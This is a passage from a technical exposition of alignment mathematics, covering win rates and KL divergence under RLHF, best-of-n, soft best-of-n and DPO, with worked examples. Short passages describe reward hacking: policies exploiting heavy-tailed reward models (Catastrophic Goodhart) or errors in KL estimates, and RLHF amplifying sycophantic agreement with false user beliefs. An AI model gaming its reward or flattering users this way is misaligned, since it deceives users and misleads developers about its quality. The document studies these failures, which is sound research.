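The distance is an average over prompts, and a policy may move much further on some than on others. Tilting the reference by raw reward moves the policy most on prompts where the reference's responses vary widely in reward. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that scoring each response by its percentile among the reference's responses removes this unevenness when ties are negligible. Percentiles then have the same distribution on every prompt, so the optimal policy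 has the same distance from the reference and the same win rate on each one.

An improvement that comes only from a lower divergence may also be weak evidence that the model has kept the behaviour its developers wanted to preserve. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that "KL distance" is a colloquial term, since the divergence lacks the formal properties of a distance. Gui and colleagues warn that policies with the same divergence can behave very differently. In their experiments, response length varied a great deal in ways that the estimated divergence didn't reflect. They add that developers must estimate the divergence from a limited sample, and that an optimiser can exploit errors in the estimate. The proofs above assume the exact divergence.

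### Why the optimal policy wins at least half the time

Under Bradley-Terry, the optimal policy's ordinary win rate against the reference is also at least 0.5 and rises as β falls, even when the objective uses reward.

For one prompt, let w(y) be the density ratio of the optimal policy, exp(s(y)/β)/Z, and let C(y) be the calibrated reward of y, whose average over a policy is that policy's win rate. Averaging C over the optimal policy is the same as averaging w · C over the reference:

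W(π*) = E[ w(y) · C(y) ], with y drawn from the reference.

Under the reference, w averages 1 and C averages 0.5. The average of a product minus the product of the averages is the covariance, so

W(π*) − 0.5 = Cov( w(y), C(y) ).

Under Bradley-Terry, C and w both increase with reward. A response with a higher reward is more likely to beat any given opponent, which raises C, and has a higher score for any increasing h, which raises w.

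Two quantities that increase together can't have a negative covariance. Draw two independent responses y and y′ from the reference and consider the product

[ w(y) − w(y′) ] · [ C(y) − C(y′) ].

Both brackets are zero or positive if y has the higher reward, and zero or negative if it has the lower reward, so their product is never negative. The average of the product is twice the covariance, so the win rate is at least 0.5 on every prompt, and above 0.5 on any prompt where the reference's responses differ in reward. For β = 1 in the example, the density ratios are 5.4, 0.6 and 0.4. Their covariance with the calibrated rewards is 0.186, which is how far the win rate of 0.686 is above 0.5.

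A similar argument covers a change in β. The optimum for a smaller weight β′ is itself a tilt of the optimum for β:

π*_β′ ∝ π*_β · exp( s · (1/β′ − 1/β) ).

The exponent increases with the score because 1/β′ is larger than 1/β. If we repeat the proof with π*_β as the starting distribution instead of the reference, and keep the same anchor, we find that lowering β can't reduce the win rate.

The divergence rises too. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) calculates both rates when the score is the reward. As 1/β increases, the optimal policy's expected reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of reward under that policy, and its divergence rises at 1/β times that variance. Both level off once the policy almost always gives the best response, because little variance is left. Among optimal policies for different values of β, a higher win rate therefore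 always comes with a larger divergence.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that the covariance identity holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, not only win rates. They apply it to how often a model agrees with a user's false belief. Agreement increases at the optimum exactly when it has a positive average covariance with the exponential weight. Unlike C, agreement has no fixed relation to reward, so whether it rises or falls can depend on β. For example, agreeing responses may have lower rewards on average but include a few with extremely high rewards. Agreement then becomes less common under a strong penalty and more common under a weak one. In both cases, the policy's win rate is at least 0.5 if the judge's preferences match the reward.

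### Policies short of the optimum

The covariance proof applies only to the optimal policy. Before training reaches that optimum, the policy can score higher than the reference on the RLHF objective and still lose most comparisons against it.

The earlier policy B, which earned 10 a fifth of the time and −1 otherwise, shows how. The policy it was compared with always earned 0, and using that policy as the reference would make B's divergence infinite. Suppose instead that the reference earns 0, 10 and −1 with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The reference's expected reward is 0.09, and its objective is also 0.09 because its divergence from itself is zero.

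B's expected reward is 1.2. Its density ratio is 20 on the excellent response and 80 on the poor one, so its divergence is 0.2 × log 20 + 0.8 × log 80, or 4.10. With β = 0.1, its objective is 1.2 − 0.41 = 0.79, above the reference's 0.09.

The excellent response beats a random reference response with probability 0.995, and the poor one with probability 0.269. B's win rate is therefore 0.2 × 0.995 + 0.8 × 0.269 = 0.414. Moving from the reference to B improves the objective but lowers the ordinary win rate and raises the divergence. Regularised correspondence still holds for the logit win rate, which rises by 1.11, but fails for the percentage that developers report.

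A stronger penalty would have excluded B, because B's objective is lower than the reference's for any β above 0.27. Applying the KL penalty to the ordinary win rate would also have excluded B, because at β = 0.1 that objective is 0.003 for B and 0.5 for the reference.

B would be an odd policy for training to produce, because moving its 0.8 probability from the poor response to the one with reward 0 would raise the objective to 1.96 and the win rate to 0.597. Training would favor that change if the model could set each probability separately. The example is more plausible when the model can't separate the two kinds of answer, as when it learns a risky style that occasionally works very well but usually annoys people.

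The KL penalty does give some protection to policies that end near the optimum. Mroueh uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two policies to the square root of half their divergence. The win rates of the two policies can't differ by more than this either. Since the shortfall in the objective is β times the divergence from π*,

| W(π) − W(π*) | ≤ √( shortfall / (2β) ).

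With β = 1, a policy within 0.02 of the best possible objective value has a win rate within 0.1 of the optimal policy's. With β = 0.1, the same shortfall allows the win rates to differ by up to 0.32. B falls short by 8.75, so the bound doesn't limit its win rate.

The bound is hard to use because a developer rarely knows the best possible value. That value is the average of β log Z over prompts, and Z can depend mostly on high-reward responses that the reference almost never produces. A few thousand samples from the reference could include none of them.

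A KL penalty can also fail to limit reward when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential rate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policy then has an arbitrarily high expected reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference. To build it, they choose a very high threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t. This adds about c to the expected reward, and the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. By Pinsker's inequality, a small divergence keeps the win rate close to 0.5, so the RLHF objective can rise without limit, for any β, with almost no gain in win rate.

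Kwa and colleagues found little sign of such tails in the two open reward models they examined. The rewards that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 short responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. They also searched for unusual text with a very high reward. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13.4 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so with any β above about 0.002 it would score below the reference after the penalty.

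## How far can selecting better samples raise the win rate?

Developers can also raise the win rate without maximising a reward. They sample responses from the reference policy, keep the better ones, and either train the model to imitate them or show them to users. The gain depends on how much the reference policy's responses differ in quality and on how strictly developers select.

### Fine-tuning on preferred responses

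In the simplest version, a developer draws two independent responses to each prompt from the reference, asks a judge which is better, and discards the loser. Supervised fine-tuning then minimises the average negative log-probability that the policy gives to the winners:

L(π) = − E[ log π(y_w | x) ], where y_w is the winning response.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the distribution of winners. A response y can win as the first or the second member of a pair. In each position, the reference draws y with probability ref(y|x), and y then beats a random opponent with probability C(x, y), its calibrated reward. Adding the two positions gives the target distribution:

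π_SFT(y|x) = 2 · ref(y|x) · C(x, y).

The probabilities add up to 1 because C averages 0.5 under the reference. The target's win rate is the average of C over its own responses, which is twice the average of C² over the reference's. Since a mean square is the variance plus the squared mean,

W(π_SFT) = 2 · E[C²] = 2 · ( Var(C) + 0.25 ) = 0.5 + 2 · Var(C).

This is Theorem 5.1 of Zhang and Ranganath. With several prompts, the variance is an average of the separate variances for each prompt.

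In the three-response example, the calibrated rewards are 0.872, 0.500 and 0.407, so the target distribution is (0.174, 0.500, 0.326). The variance of the rewards under the reference policy is 0.0173, which gives a win rate of 0.535. If people liked all the reference's responses equally, the variance would be zero, and fine-tuning would not raise the win rate no matter how many labels the developer collected. Zhang and Ranganath therefore suggest collecting preferences over more varied responses.

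They also prove that the target's win rate stays below 1 if the reference can give at least three different responses. In fact, the win rate is at most 2/3, whatever people's preferences are. If we draw three responses from the reference and judge each pair independently, each response has probability E[C²] of beating both of the others. At most one of the three can do so, which means that E[C²] is at most 1/3 and the win rate is at most 2/3.

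The limit is so low because the density ratio equals 2C, which can't exceed 2. A response that the reference gives 10% of the time can therefore rise to 20% at most.

### Stricter filters

A developer can be choosier about which responses to keep. Let A(x, y) be the average chance that a filter keeps y when it appears with a random opponent. The target distribution is then ref · A / E[A], and Theorem 5.2 of Zhang and Ranganath gives its win rate on one prompt as

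W = 0.5 + Cov(A, C) / E[A].

This is the same covariance identity used for the RLHF optimum's win rate, with A / E[A] as the density ratio. If the filter keeps every winner, A equals C and E[A] is 0.5, so the covariance is again twice the variance of C.

Suppose two judges compare each pair independently, and the developer keeps the winner only if the judges agree. In the running example, they agree on 57% of pairs, so the developer loses the other 43% as training data. The target becomes (0.273, 0.474, 0.253), and its win rate is 0.578, which roughly doubles the gain over 0.5.

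Making a filter stricter doesn't by itself raise the win rate. A filter that keeps only very short answers may have a tiny E[A], but if people prefer longer answers, the covariance is negative and the win rate falls.

Another option is to repeat the original procedure with new pairs drawn from the fine-tuned policy. In the example, the second round's target is (0.293, 0.463, 0.244), with a win rate of 0.586 against the original reference. Each round can at most double a response's probability from the previous round, so several rounds can go well beyond the limit for one round.

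The candidates can also come from a different policy q. If the developer keeps those that beat a random reference response, the win rate on one prompt is W(q) + Var(C) / W(q), according to a lemma by Zhang and Ranganath, where the variance is over q's responses. A better source of candidates raises the first term, but the second shrinks if q's responses are all about equally good.

### What a lower fine-tuning loss guarantees

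Fine-tuning on preferred responses isn't consistent with win rate. In the example, the policy with the lowest possible loss wins 53.5% of comparisons, while the policy that always answers *a* wins 87.2%. More data and longer training would only bring the model closer to 53.5%.

It also lacks correspondence. The loss is 1.047 for the reference and 1.017 for the fine-tuning target. The RLHF optimum for β = 1, which gives the responses probabilities of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, has a much worse loss of 1.306 and a win rate of 0.686. Moving from this policy to the fine-tuning target improves the loss but lowers the win rate to 0.535. Changing h would not restore correspondence, because the RLHF optimum gives the best response more often than the fine-tuning target does and the worst one less often, so it has the higher h-win rate for every increasing h.

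Even regularised correspondence can fail. Compare these two policies:

| Policy (a, b, c) | Fine-tuning loss | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.300, 0.699, 0.001) | 2.64 | 0.612 | 0.558 |
| (0.050, 0.050, 0.900) | 2.05 | 0.435 | 0.580 |

The second policy has a better loss, but it wins less often and is further from the reference. The loss heavily penalises the first policy for almost never producing c, which appears in about a third of the training examples because it fairly often beats b or another c.

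Both of these policies have a worse loss than the reference, and for a good reason. A policy with a *better* loss than the reference always wins more than half its comparisons. Since log t is never larger than t − 1,

L(ref) − L(π) = E[ log( π(y_w|x) / ref(y_w|x) ) ] ≤ E[ π(y_w|x) / ref(y_w|x) ] − 1.

The winners follow the distribution 2 · ref · C, so averaging π/ref over them gives twice the average of C under π, or 2W(π). Rearranging gives

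W(π) ≥ 0.5 + ( L(ref) − L(π) ) / 2.

A fall of 0.02 in the loss from its starting value therefore guarantees a win rate of at least 0.51. Policy B showed that the RLHF objective has no such guarantee. The guarantee assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference and, like the earlier guarantees, that the judge stays the same. It applies to the average loss over all possible winners. A developer should estimate this average on held-out pairs, since a model can lower its training loss by memorising.

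### Best-of-n

Best-of-n keeps only the highest-rewarded of n responses, so it selects more strictly than a single comparison. Its win rate and divergence have simple formulas if rewards are continuous, there are no ties, and the response with the higher reward always wins.

Best-of-n picks the best of n responses from the reference, and we compare that pick with one more response from the reference. Best-of-n loses only if the extra response is the best of all n + 1, which has probability 1/(n + 1), so its win rate is n/(n + 1).

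For the divergence, replace each reward with its quantile u, the share of the reference's responses that have a lower reward. Quantiles of random reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n has density n · u^(n−1), and because the original density is 1, this is also the density ratio. Averaging its logarithm gives

KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since log u averages −1/n when u is the highest of n.

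Gui and colleagues note that these values are the same for every prompt and every reward model. Increasing n never lowers the win rate, because an extra candidate can't reduce the reward of the response that best-of-n selects.

When preferences have no noise, best-of-2 sampling produces exactly the distribution that fine-tuning targets. A response's calibrated reward C is then its quantile u, so the fine-tuning density ratio 2C equals the best-of-2 ratio 2u. A uniformly distributed quantile has variance 1/12, so Theorem 5.1 gives a win rate of 0.5 + 2/12 = 2/3, which matches the best-of-n win rate n/(n + 1) for n = 2. When judges are inconsistent, some worse responses win, and fine-tuning raises the win rate less.

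Real language models have a discrete set of responses and can produce the same one twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that both formulas are upper bounds in this case. Many earlier papers treated the divergence formula as exact.

The bounds can be far off if there are few likely responses. Suppose the reference gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability. Best-of-4 gives the bad answer only 1/16 of the time, so its divergence is 0.459 and its win rate is 0.719, while the formulas give 0.636 and 0.8. As n grows, the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.693, while the divergence formula grows without limit. The win rate approaches 0.75, because the reference also gives the good answer half the time and those comparisons are ties.

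If no response has a probability above δ, the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ below the value its formula gives, and the true win rate is at most (n − 1)δ/2 below its own. When δ is one in a million and n = 100, these errors are below 0.02 and 0.00005. The formulas are therefore accurate for an open-ended essay prompt but can fail for "What is the capital of France?", where the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Comparisons that use the divergence formula overstate how far best-of-n moves from the reference, which makes best-of-n look worse than it is.

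Best-of-n generates n responses for every answer a user sees, so developers may prefer to train a model to imitate it. In theory, supervised fine-tuning on the selected responses reproduces the best-of-n distribution, but Gui and colleagues found that in practice it barely improved on the reference, because it uses data inefficiently. Their method, BoNBoN, also learns from the worst of each n responses. For a perfect imitation of best-of-n, the log density ratio of the best response exceeds that of the worst by an average of (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is 18.15 for n = 8. BoNBoN uses this average as the target for the gap between the two ratios during training.

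### The highest win rate at a given distance

Another policy might reach the same win rate as best-of-n while staying closer to the reference. Gui and colleagues work out the highest win rate any policy can reach at a fixed divergence from the reference. The calibrated reward is now the quantile u, so they maximise its average at that divergence. The solution is again an exponential tilt of the reference, here by exp(c · u), with c = 1/β.

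Since u is evenly spread under the reference, the normalising constant is the integral of exp(cu) from 0 to 1:

Z = (e^c − 1) / c.

The optimal policy's win rate is the average of u under the tilted density, which is the derivative of log Z:

W = e^c / (e^c − 1) − 1/c.

The log density ratio is cu − log Z, and averaging it gives the divergence:

KL = c · W − log Z.

With c = 4.8, Z is 25.1, so the win rate is 0.80 and the divergence is 3.84 − 3.22, or 0.617. Best-of-4 has the same win rate but a slightly higher divergence, 0.636.

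| n | Best-of-n win rate | Best-of-n KL | Lowest KL for that win rate | Highest win rate at best-of-n's KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.193 | 0.173 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.617 | 0.804 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 1.204 | 1.197 | 0.890 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.835 | 1.833 | 0.941 |

The gap in win rate between best-of-n and the optimum is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point. For larger n, the gap is so small that a more elaborate method could hardly improve on best-of-n by this measure.

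The higher the win rate already is, the more divergence from the reference policy it takes to raise it by a given amount. When the win rate is close to 100%, halving the share of comparisons that the policy loses requires another log 2, or 0.69, of divergence. With best-of-n, it also requires about twice as many samples.

Some sensible selection rules don't come this close, such as sampling until a response passes a fixed reward threshold. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that if a fraction w of the reference's responses pass, this rule has a win rate of 1 − w/2 and a divergence of log(1/w). A win rate of 0.80 therefore requires w = 0.4 and a divergence of 0.916, compared with 0.636 for best-of-4. But threshold sampling needs only 2.5 draws on average, so a developer who cares more about limiting computation than divergence may prefer it.

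Best-of-n can also fall well short of the optimum if the win rate counts how often people prefer one response to another. In the running example, best-of-4 gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.344, 0.630 and 0.026, at a divergence of 0.50. If the response with the higher reward always wins, its win rate is 0.742, close to the maximum of 0.747 at that divergence. But with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, its win rate is 0.626, while tilting the reference by reward achieves 0.666 at the same divergence.

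The difference arises because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. It almost eliminates c in favour of b, although people prefer b to c only 60% of the time. The tilted policy also uses the size of the rewards, so it uses more of its limited movement from the reference policy to make a more likely. Gui and colleagues' result therefore supports best-of-n most strongly when judges are consistent.

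Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, ask when best-of-n gives exactly the same distribution as maximising expected reward under a KL constraint. The RLHF optimum multiplies the reference density by exp(r/β), up to a constant, and best-of-n multiplies it by u^(n−1). They match only if

r = b + β(n − 1) · log u

for some constant b. Rewards must therefore have a maximum, b, and become exponentially rarer below it. This exact match requires continuous responses. For d equally likely responses with rewards that follow the same formula, the divergence between the two policies is about n / (8(n − 2)d²) when n is at least 4. With n = 10 and d = 100, it is only 0.000016.

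The two methods also provably become alike for long outputs, in the sense that the divergence between their policies, divided by the output length, tends to zero. This holds if each token depends only on a limited stretch of recent text and the reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring pieces of text. It also requires n to grow exponentially with length. At a divergence budget of 0.1 per token, an answer of 100 tokens would need e^10, or about 22,000, samples. A reward that adds up local scores can represent a penalty for repetition, but it models an argument's coherence poorly.

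### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n uses the size of the rewards. It draws n responses from the reference and selects one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), where r is a response's reward. It almost always selects the response with the highest reward when β is very small, as ordinary best-of-n does, and selects almost evenly when β is very large, so its output stays close to the reference distribution. If β stays fixed and n grows, the output distribution approaches the RLHF optimum for that β. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* credits the method to Verdun and colleagues (2025).

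With β = 1, soft best-of-2 selects y over z with probability exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))), which is the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge prefers y. Its outputs therefore have the same distribution as the winners in a preference dataset. In the running example, its win rate is 0.535, the same as the fine-tuning target's.

With four draws, the probabilities become (0.275, 0.457, 0.268), the win rate is 0.578 and the divergence is 0.130. To three decimal places, this is the highest win rate any policy can reach at that divergence, so the soft version avoids the shortfall that ordinary best-of-4 has in this example. With β = 1, however, adding more draws raises the win rate only towards 0.686, the RLHF optimum's value, while ordinary best-of-n approaches 0.872.

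*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* proves that, for any n, soft best-of-n is never further from the reference than the RLHF optimum with the same β. A developer who knows the optimum's distance from the reference therefore has an upper bound on the sampled policy's distance.

The same work gives an upper bound that developers can estimate without knowing the probability of any response. For each batch, they calculate the selection probabilities λ_1, …, λ_n and then

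D = Σ λ_i · log( n · λ_i ).

D is zero if all n responses are equally likely to be chosen and log n if one is certain to be chosen. In the example, a batch of a, b, b and c has selection probabilities of 0.771, 0.086, 0.086 and 0.057, so D is 0.60. Averaged over many batches, D is at least as large as the divergence of soft best-of-n, and it exceeds the RLHF optimum's divergence by less than log 2.

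Earlier bounds depended on the largest possible reward and could be much looser. The margin of log 2 is probably also larger than necessary, since a numerical search found no case with a margin much above 0.15. In tests with eight possible responses, where the exact divergence is known, the average of D stayed close to that divergence whether the high rewards were on common or rare responses.

### When best-of-n follows training

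If a developer trains a policy and also uses best-of-n when answering users, the policy with the highest ordinary win rate for its distance from the reference policy is usually the wrong one to train. Balashankar and colleagues instead compare the trained and reference policies after applying the same selection procedure to both.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that one policy always gives a response at quantile 0.7 of the reference's distribution, while a second gives a response at quantile 0.95 half the time and at quantile 0.3 the other half. With ordinary sampling, the first policy has a win rate of 0.7 and the second 0.625.

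Best-of-n favors a policy that occasionally produces excellent responses, even if it also produces bad ones. When both the policy and the reference use best-of-4, a response at quantile u beats all four reference responses with probability u⁴. The steady policy gains nothing from extra draws, so its win rate drops to 0.7⁴, or 0.24. The erratic policy's win rate rises to 0.764 because 15 out of 16 batches contain at least one excellent response.

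Balashankar and colleagues prove that a suitable change to the reward lets ordinary RLHF find the best policy for such a procedure. The right reward for a response is the rate at which the final win rate rises as the policy makes that response more likely. For best-of-N, if F(v) is the share of the trained policy's responses below quantile v, it is

Φ(u) = −N² ∫ F(v)^(N−1) · v^(N−1) dv, integrated from u to 1.

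At the start of training, the policy is the reference, so F(v) = v. With N = 4, moving a response from the bottom quantile to the median then raises Φ by 0.018, and moving it from the median to the top raises Φ by 2.27. Both moves would increase ordinary calibrated reward by the same amount.

The reward depends on the policy through F, and the policy depends on the reward because its density is proportional to exp(Φ(u)/β). The researchers therefore alternate between the two equations until the reward and policy stop changing. For an arbitrary procedure, this would be impractical on a real language model because it would require summing over every possible response. But best-of-N uses only ranks, so they can solve the equations once on a simple continuous model and use the solution for any reference policy and reward.

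Their calculations for best-of-4 show that the rewards u and log u, which are optimal or nearly optimal for the ordinary win rate, do worse than the solution of these equations, while the simpler reward e^(10u) comes close to it. For worst-of-4, the jailbreaking case, −e^(−10u) works well because it concentrates on the lowest quantiles.

In training runs with PaLM-2, the transformed reward gave best-of-4 win rates up to 3% higher than the best competing method on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. For harmlessness, the worst-of-4 win rate was up to 5% higher. The researchers also tested the best-of-N rewards on helpfulness with 2 and 32 draws. With two draws, e^(5u) did better than e^(10u), as their calculations predicted. Both beat the competing methods at every N tested, so a developer can benefit without knowing N precisely. A reward model again judged the outputs, so the gains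 may differ with human judges.

### Estimating the result from samples

Before deploying best-of-n, a developer can estimate its win rate from a single pool of reference responses. If the pool contains M responses ranked by reward, the response in position k from the bottom is the best of a random group of n with probability

(k − 1 choose n − 1) / (M choose n),

where "M choose n" is the number of different groups of n. With ten responses and n = 4, the top three have probabilities of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.17. Multiplying each response's probability by its estimated chance of beating a fresh reference response, and adding up the results, gives an estimate of the best-of-4 win rate. The same pool also serves for every n up to M.

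*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* extends this calculation to cases where developers can sample from a model but can't see the probabilities of its responses. The method starts with predicted rewards and corrects them with recorded outcomes, giving more weight to outcomes for responses that best-of-n would select often. Without ties, the weight is the density ratio n · u^(n−1), where u is the share of the model's responses that score lower, which developers can estimate from samples. The researchers estimated average reward, but the same method estimates a win rate if the recorded outcome is whether a response beat one from the reference policy.

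The method can also choose n. For each candidate value, it calculates a lower confidence limit on the improvement over the reference, adjusted for the number of candidates. It then selects the n with the highest limit, or a single sample if no limit is above zero. This caution is useful because the score that ranks responses may differ from the outcome developers want. For three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the selected responses' average score kept rising with n, but their accuracy peaked and then fell.

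## Does a lower DPO loss mean a higher win rate?

A lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, or even regularised correspondence. Unlike fine-tuning on preferred responses, DPO also uses the losing response in each pair. In theory, it reaches the same policy as RLHF without needing a reward model or reinforcement learning.

### From the KL-penalised optimum to the DPO loss

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, restate the derivation of DPO and credit it to Rafailov and colleagues (2023). It starts from the earlier equation for the RLHF optimum, in which the reward of y is β log( π*(y|x) / ref(y|x) ) plus β log Z(x). The constant Z(x) is impractical to compute for a language model, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry probability:

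P(y beats z) = σ( β log( π*(y|x) / ref(y|x) ) − β log( π*(z|x) / ref(z|x) ) ).

The next step is to put the policy being trained, π, in place of π*. Any policy then implies a preference probability for any pair of responses, which we can write Q(y beats z). The quantity β log(π/ref) plays the part of the reward, and researchers call it the implicit reward. DPO adjusts the policy until its implied probabilities fit the recorded choices, by minimising

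L(π) = − E[ log Q(y_w beats y_l) ],

where y_w is again the winning response and y_l is the losing one.

With β = 1, Q(y beats z) is the density ratio of y divided by the sum of the density ratios of y and z. In the three-response example, the RLHF optimum has density ratios of 5.4, 0.6 and 0.4, so it gives a probability of 5.4/6.0 = 0.9 that a beats b and 0.6/1.0 = 0.6 that b beats c. These are the judge's true probabilities. The reference has a density ratio of 1 on every response, so it gives 0.5 for every pair, and its loss is log 2, or 0.693.

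### One shared optimum, two ways of falling short

If the judge prefers y to z with probability P, the average loss on that pair is

−P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q).

The expected DPO loss on a pair equals the entropy of the judge's choice, which no policy can change, plus the KL divergence between the true preference probability P and the probability Q that the policy implies. Minimising the DPO loss therefore minimises the average mismatch between the true and implied probabilities. Gopalan and colleagues prove this in Proposition 1, with each pair weighted by how many times it appears in the data.

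If the policy can take any form and the comparisons link all the responses, only π* reduces the mismatch to zero. DPO then has regularised win-rate consistency, because π* has the highest expected reward of any policy at the same distance from the reference.

The DPO loss and the RLHF objective have the same optimal policy, π*, but they can rank other policies differently. A policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective is β · KL(π ‖ π*), which is an average over the responses that the policy itself produces. Its shortfall on the DPO loss is an average over the pairs in the data. A policy can therefore have a small shortfall on one and a large shortfall on the other.

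### Responses that the data leave out

If the dataset for the running example compares only a and b, and β = 1, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.325 when Q(a beats b) = 0.9. This requires the density ratio of a to be nine times that of b, so a must be 1.8 times as likely as b under the policy. The loss does not constrain the probability of c.

| Policy (a, b, c) | DPO loss | Win rate | KL from reference |
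|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.100, 0.500, 0.400) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0 |
| (0.018, 0.010, 0.972) | 0.325 | 0.416 | 0.79 |
| (0.600, 0.333, 0.067) | 0.325 | 0.717 | 0.82 |

The last two policies both minimise the loss, but one loses most comparisons with the reference and the other wins most. Across all policies with this minimal loss, win rates range from just above 0.407 to 0.739. Moving from the reference to the second policy in the table reduces the loss to its minimum but lowers the win rate and increases the divergence, so regularised correspondence fails too. Where training moves the spare probability depends on the optimiser and the model.

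Zhang and Ranganath attribute the failure of a lower DPO loss to guarantee a higher win rate to the loss not meeting the prevalence condition. The loss weights responses by how often they appear in the data, whereas a win rate weights them by how often the policy produces them.

Drawing both responses in each pair from the reference isn't enough to avoid the problem, as Zhang and Ranganath show using a reference that never produces the worst response. A policy that often produces it would be infinitely far from that reference, but the distance becomes finite if the reference instead produces a 60% of the time, b almost 40% and c one time in a million. With the same preferences as before, a dataset of 100,000 pairs would then contain no c about 82% of the time.

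A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.093, 0.007 and 0.900 implies the right probability for a against b. Its loss is therefore within 0.0001 of the minimum, even with unlimited data, but its win rate is 0.24.

The fine-tuning loss of the previous section did better here, since any policy that improved on the reference's loss was certain to win more than half its comparisons. For DPO with both responses drawn from the reference, a similar argument gives only

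L(ref) − L(π) ≤ 2β · Cov( log w(y), C(y) ),

where w is the density ratio and C the calibrated reward. To prove it, let t be the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The loss on one comparison, −log σ(t), lies above its tangent at zero, which is log 2 − t/2, and the average of t over all comparisons is 4β times the covariance.

An improvement in the loss therefore ensures that C has a positive covariance with the logarithm of the density ratio, but the gain in win rate is the covariance of C with the density ratio itself. In the one-in-a-million example, c has a density ratio of 900,000, which has a very large effect on the covariance with the ratio. The logarithm of 900,000 is only 13.7, and the reference produces c too rarely for that to have much effect on the covariance with the logarithm.

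### Drawing new comparisons from the policy

Developers can also generate comparisons during training, taking one response from the current policy and one from the reference. The loss then weights each of the policy's responses by how often the policy produces it. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a lower loss still doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, even with the exact preference probability for every pair.

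Their counterexample uses the three responses of the running example, with β = 1, and compares the policies (0.60, 0.07, 0.33) and (0.56, 0.43, 0.01). The first has density ratios of 6, 0.14 and 0.825. It therefore implies that b beats c with probability 0.14/0.965 = 0.145, although the true probability is 0.6. Its average loss on that comparison is

−0.6 × log 0.145 − 0.4 × log 0.855 = 1.221.

The other comparisons work in the same way:

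| Comparison | True probability | Implied by (0.60, 0.07, 0.33) | Loss | Implied by (0.56, 0.43, 0.01) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.900 | 0.977 | 0.399 | 0.867 | 0.330 |
| a over c | 0.931 | 0.879 | 0.266 | 0.996 | 0.378 |
| b over c | 0.600 | 0.145 | 1.221 | 0.972 | 1.444 |
| Same response twice | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

For the first policy, a meets b in 30.7% of the comparisons. This happens when the policy gives a and the reference gives b (0.60 × 0.5), or the other way round (0.07 × 0.1). The remaining frequencies are 27.3% for a and c, 19.3% for b and c, and 22.7% for identical responses. The loss is therefore

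0.307 × 0.399 + 0.273 × 0.266 + 0.193 × 1.221 + 0.227 × 0.693 = 0.588.

The same calculation gives 0.638 for the second policy. The first policy has the lower loss, but it also has a lower win rate (0.693 against 0.708) and a higher divergence (0.874 against 0.863). Regularised correspondence therefore fails for the ordinary win rate, though the margins are small.

The first policy puts b and c in the wrong order. The second has the right order but implies near-certainty that b beats c, when people prefer c 40% of the time. A logarithmic loss rises steeply for confident predictions that are often wrong, whereas replacing c with b affects the win rate only by raising the chance of winning from 0.407 to 0.500.

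Choosing another h doesn't rescue the guarantee. The first policy gives a slightly more often, so an h that valued a highly enough would rank it above the second. But consider these two policies:

| Policy (a, b, c) | DPO loss | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8000, 0.0110, 0.1890) | 0.621 | 0.780 | 1.480 |
| (0.8000, 0.1996, 0.0004) | 0.661 | 0.798 | 1.477 |

The two policies give response a equally often, and the second gives b in most of the cases where the first gives c. The second therefore has a higher h-win rate for every increasing h and a lower divergence, but its loss is higher. Both losses are below the reference's 0.693, so training could plausibly pass through policies with such losses.

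With fresh sampling, the policy also influences which comparisons enter the average, so it can lower the loss by producing responses whose comparisons are easy to predict. The RLHF optimum has a loss of 0.476, but the policy (0.60, 0.26, 0.14) has a loss of 0.459, because a's comparisons are the most one-sided. Zhang and Ranganath note that existing online versions of DPO ignore this influence when they calculate each training step. π* therefore remains a resting point for training, but it does not have the lowest reported loss.

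They recommend that developers choose among saved versions of a DPO model by measuring win rate, and not by the loss on held-out pairs.

### IPO and other direct losses

Zhang and Ranganath extend both objections to direct alignment methods in general, which fit the policy to preference pairs without reinforcement learning. One such method, IPO, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. For each pair, IPO subtracts the loser's log density ratio from the winner's and measures how far the result is from a fixed target of 1/(2β).

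The objection about missing responses applies equally to any loss that depends only on such gaps. If the data compare only a and b, the policies (0.018, 0.010, 0.972) and (0.600, 0.333, 0.067) have the same gap, log 9, so every such loss has the same value for both. A loss that also uses the individual probabilities could differ between them, but it would still be an average over the pairs in the data.

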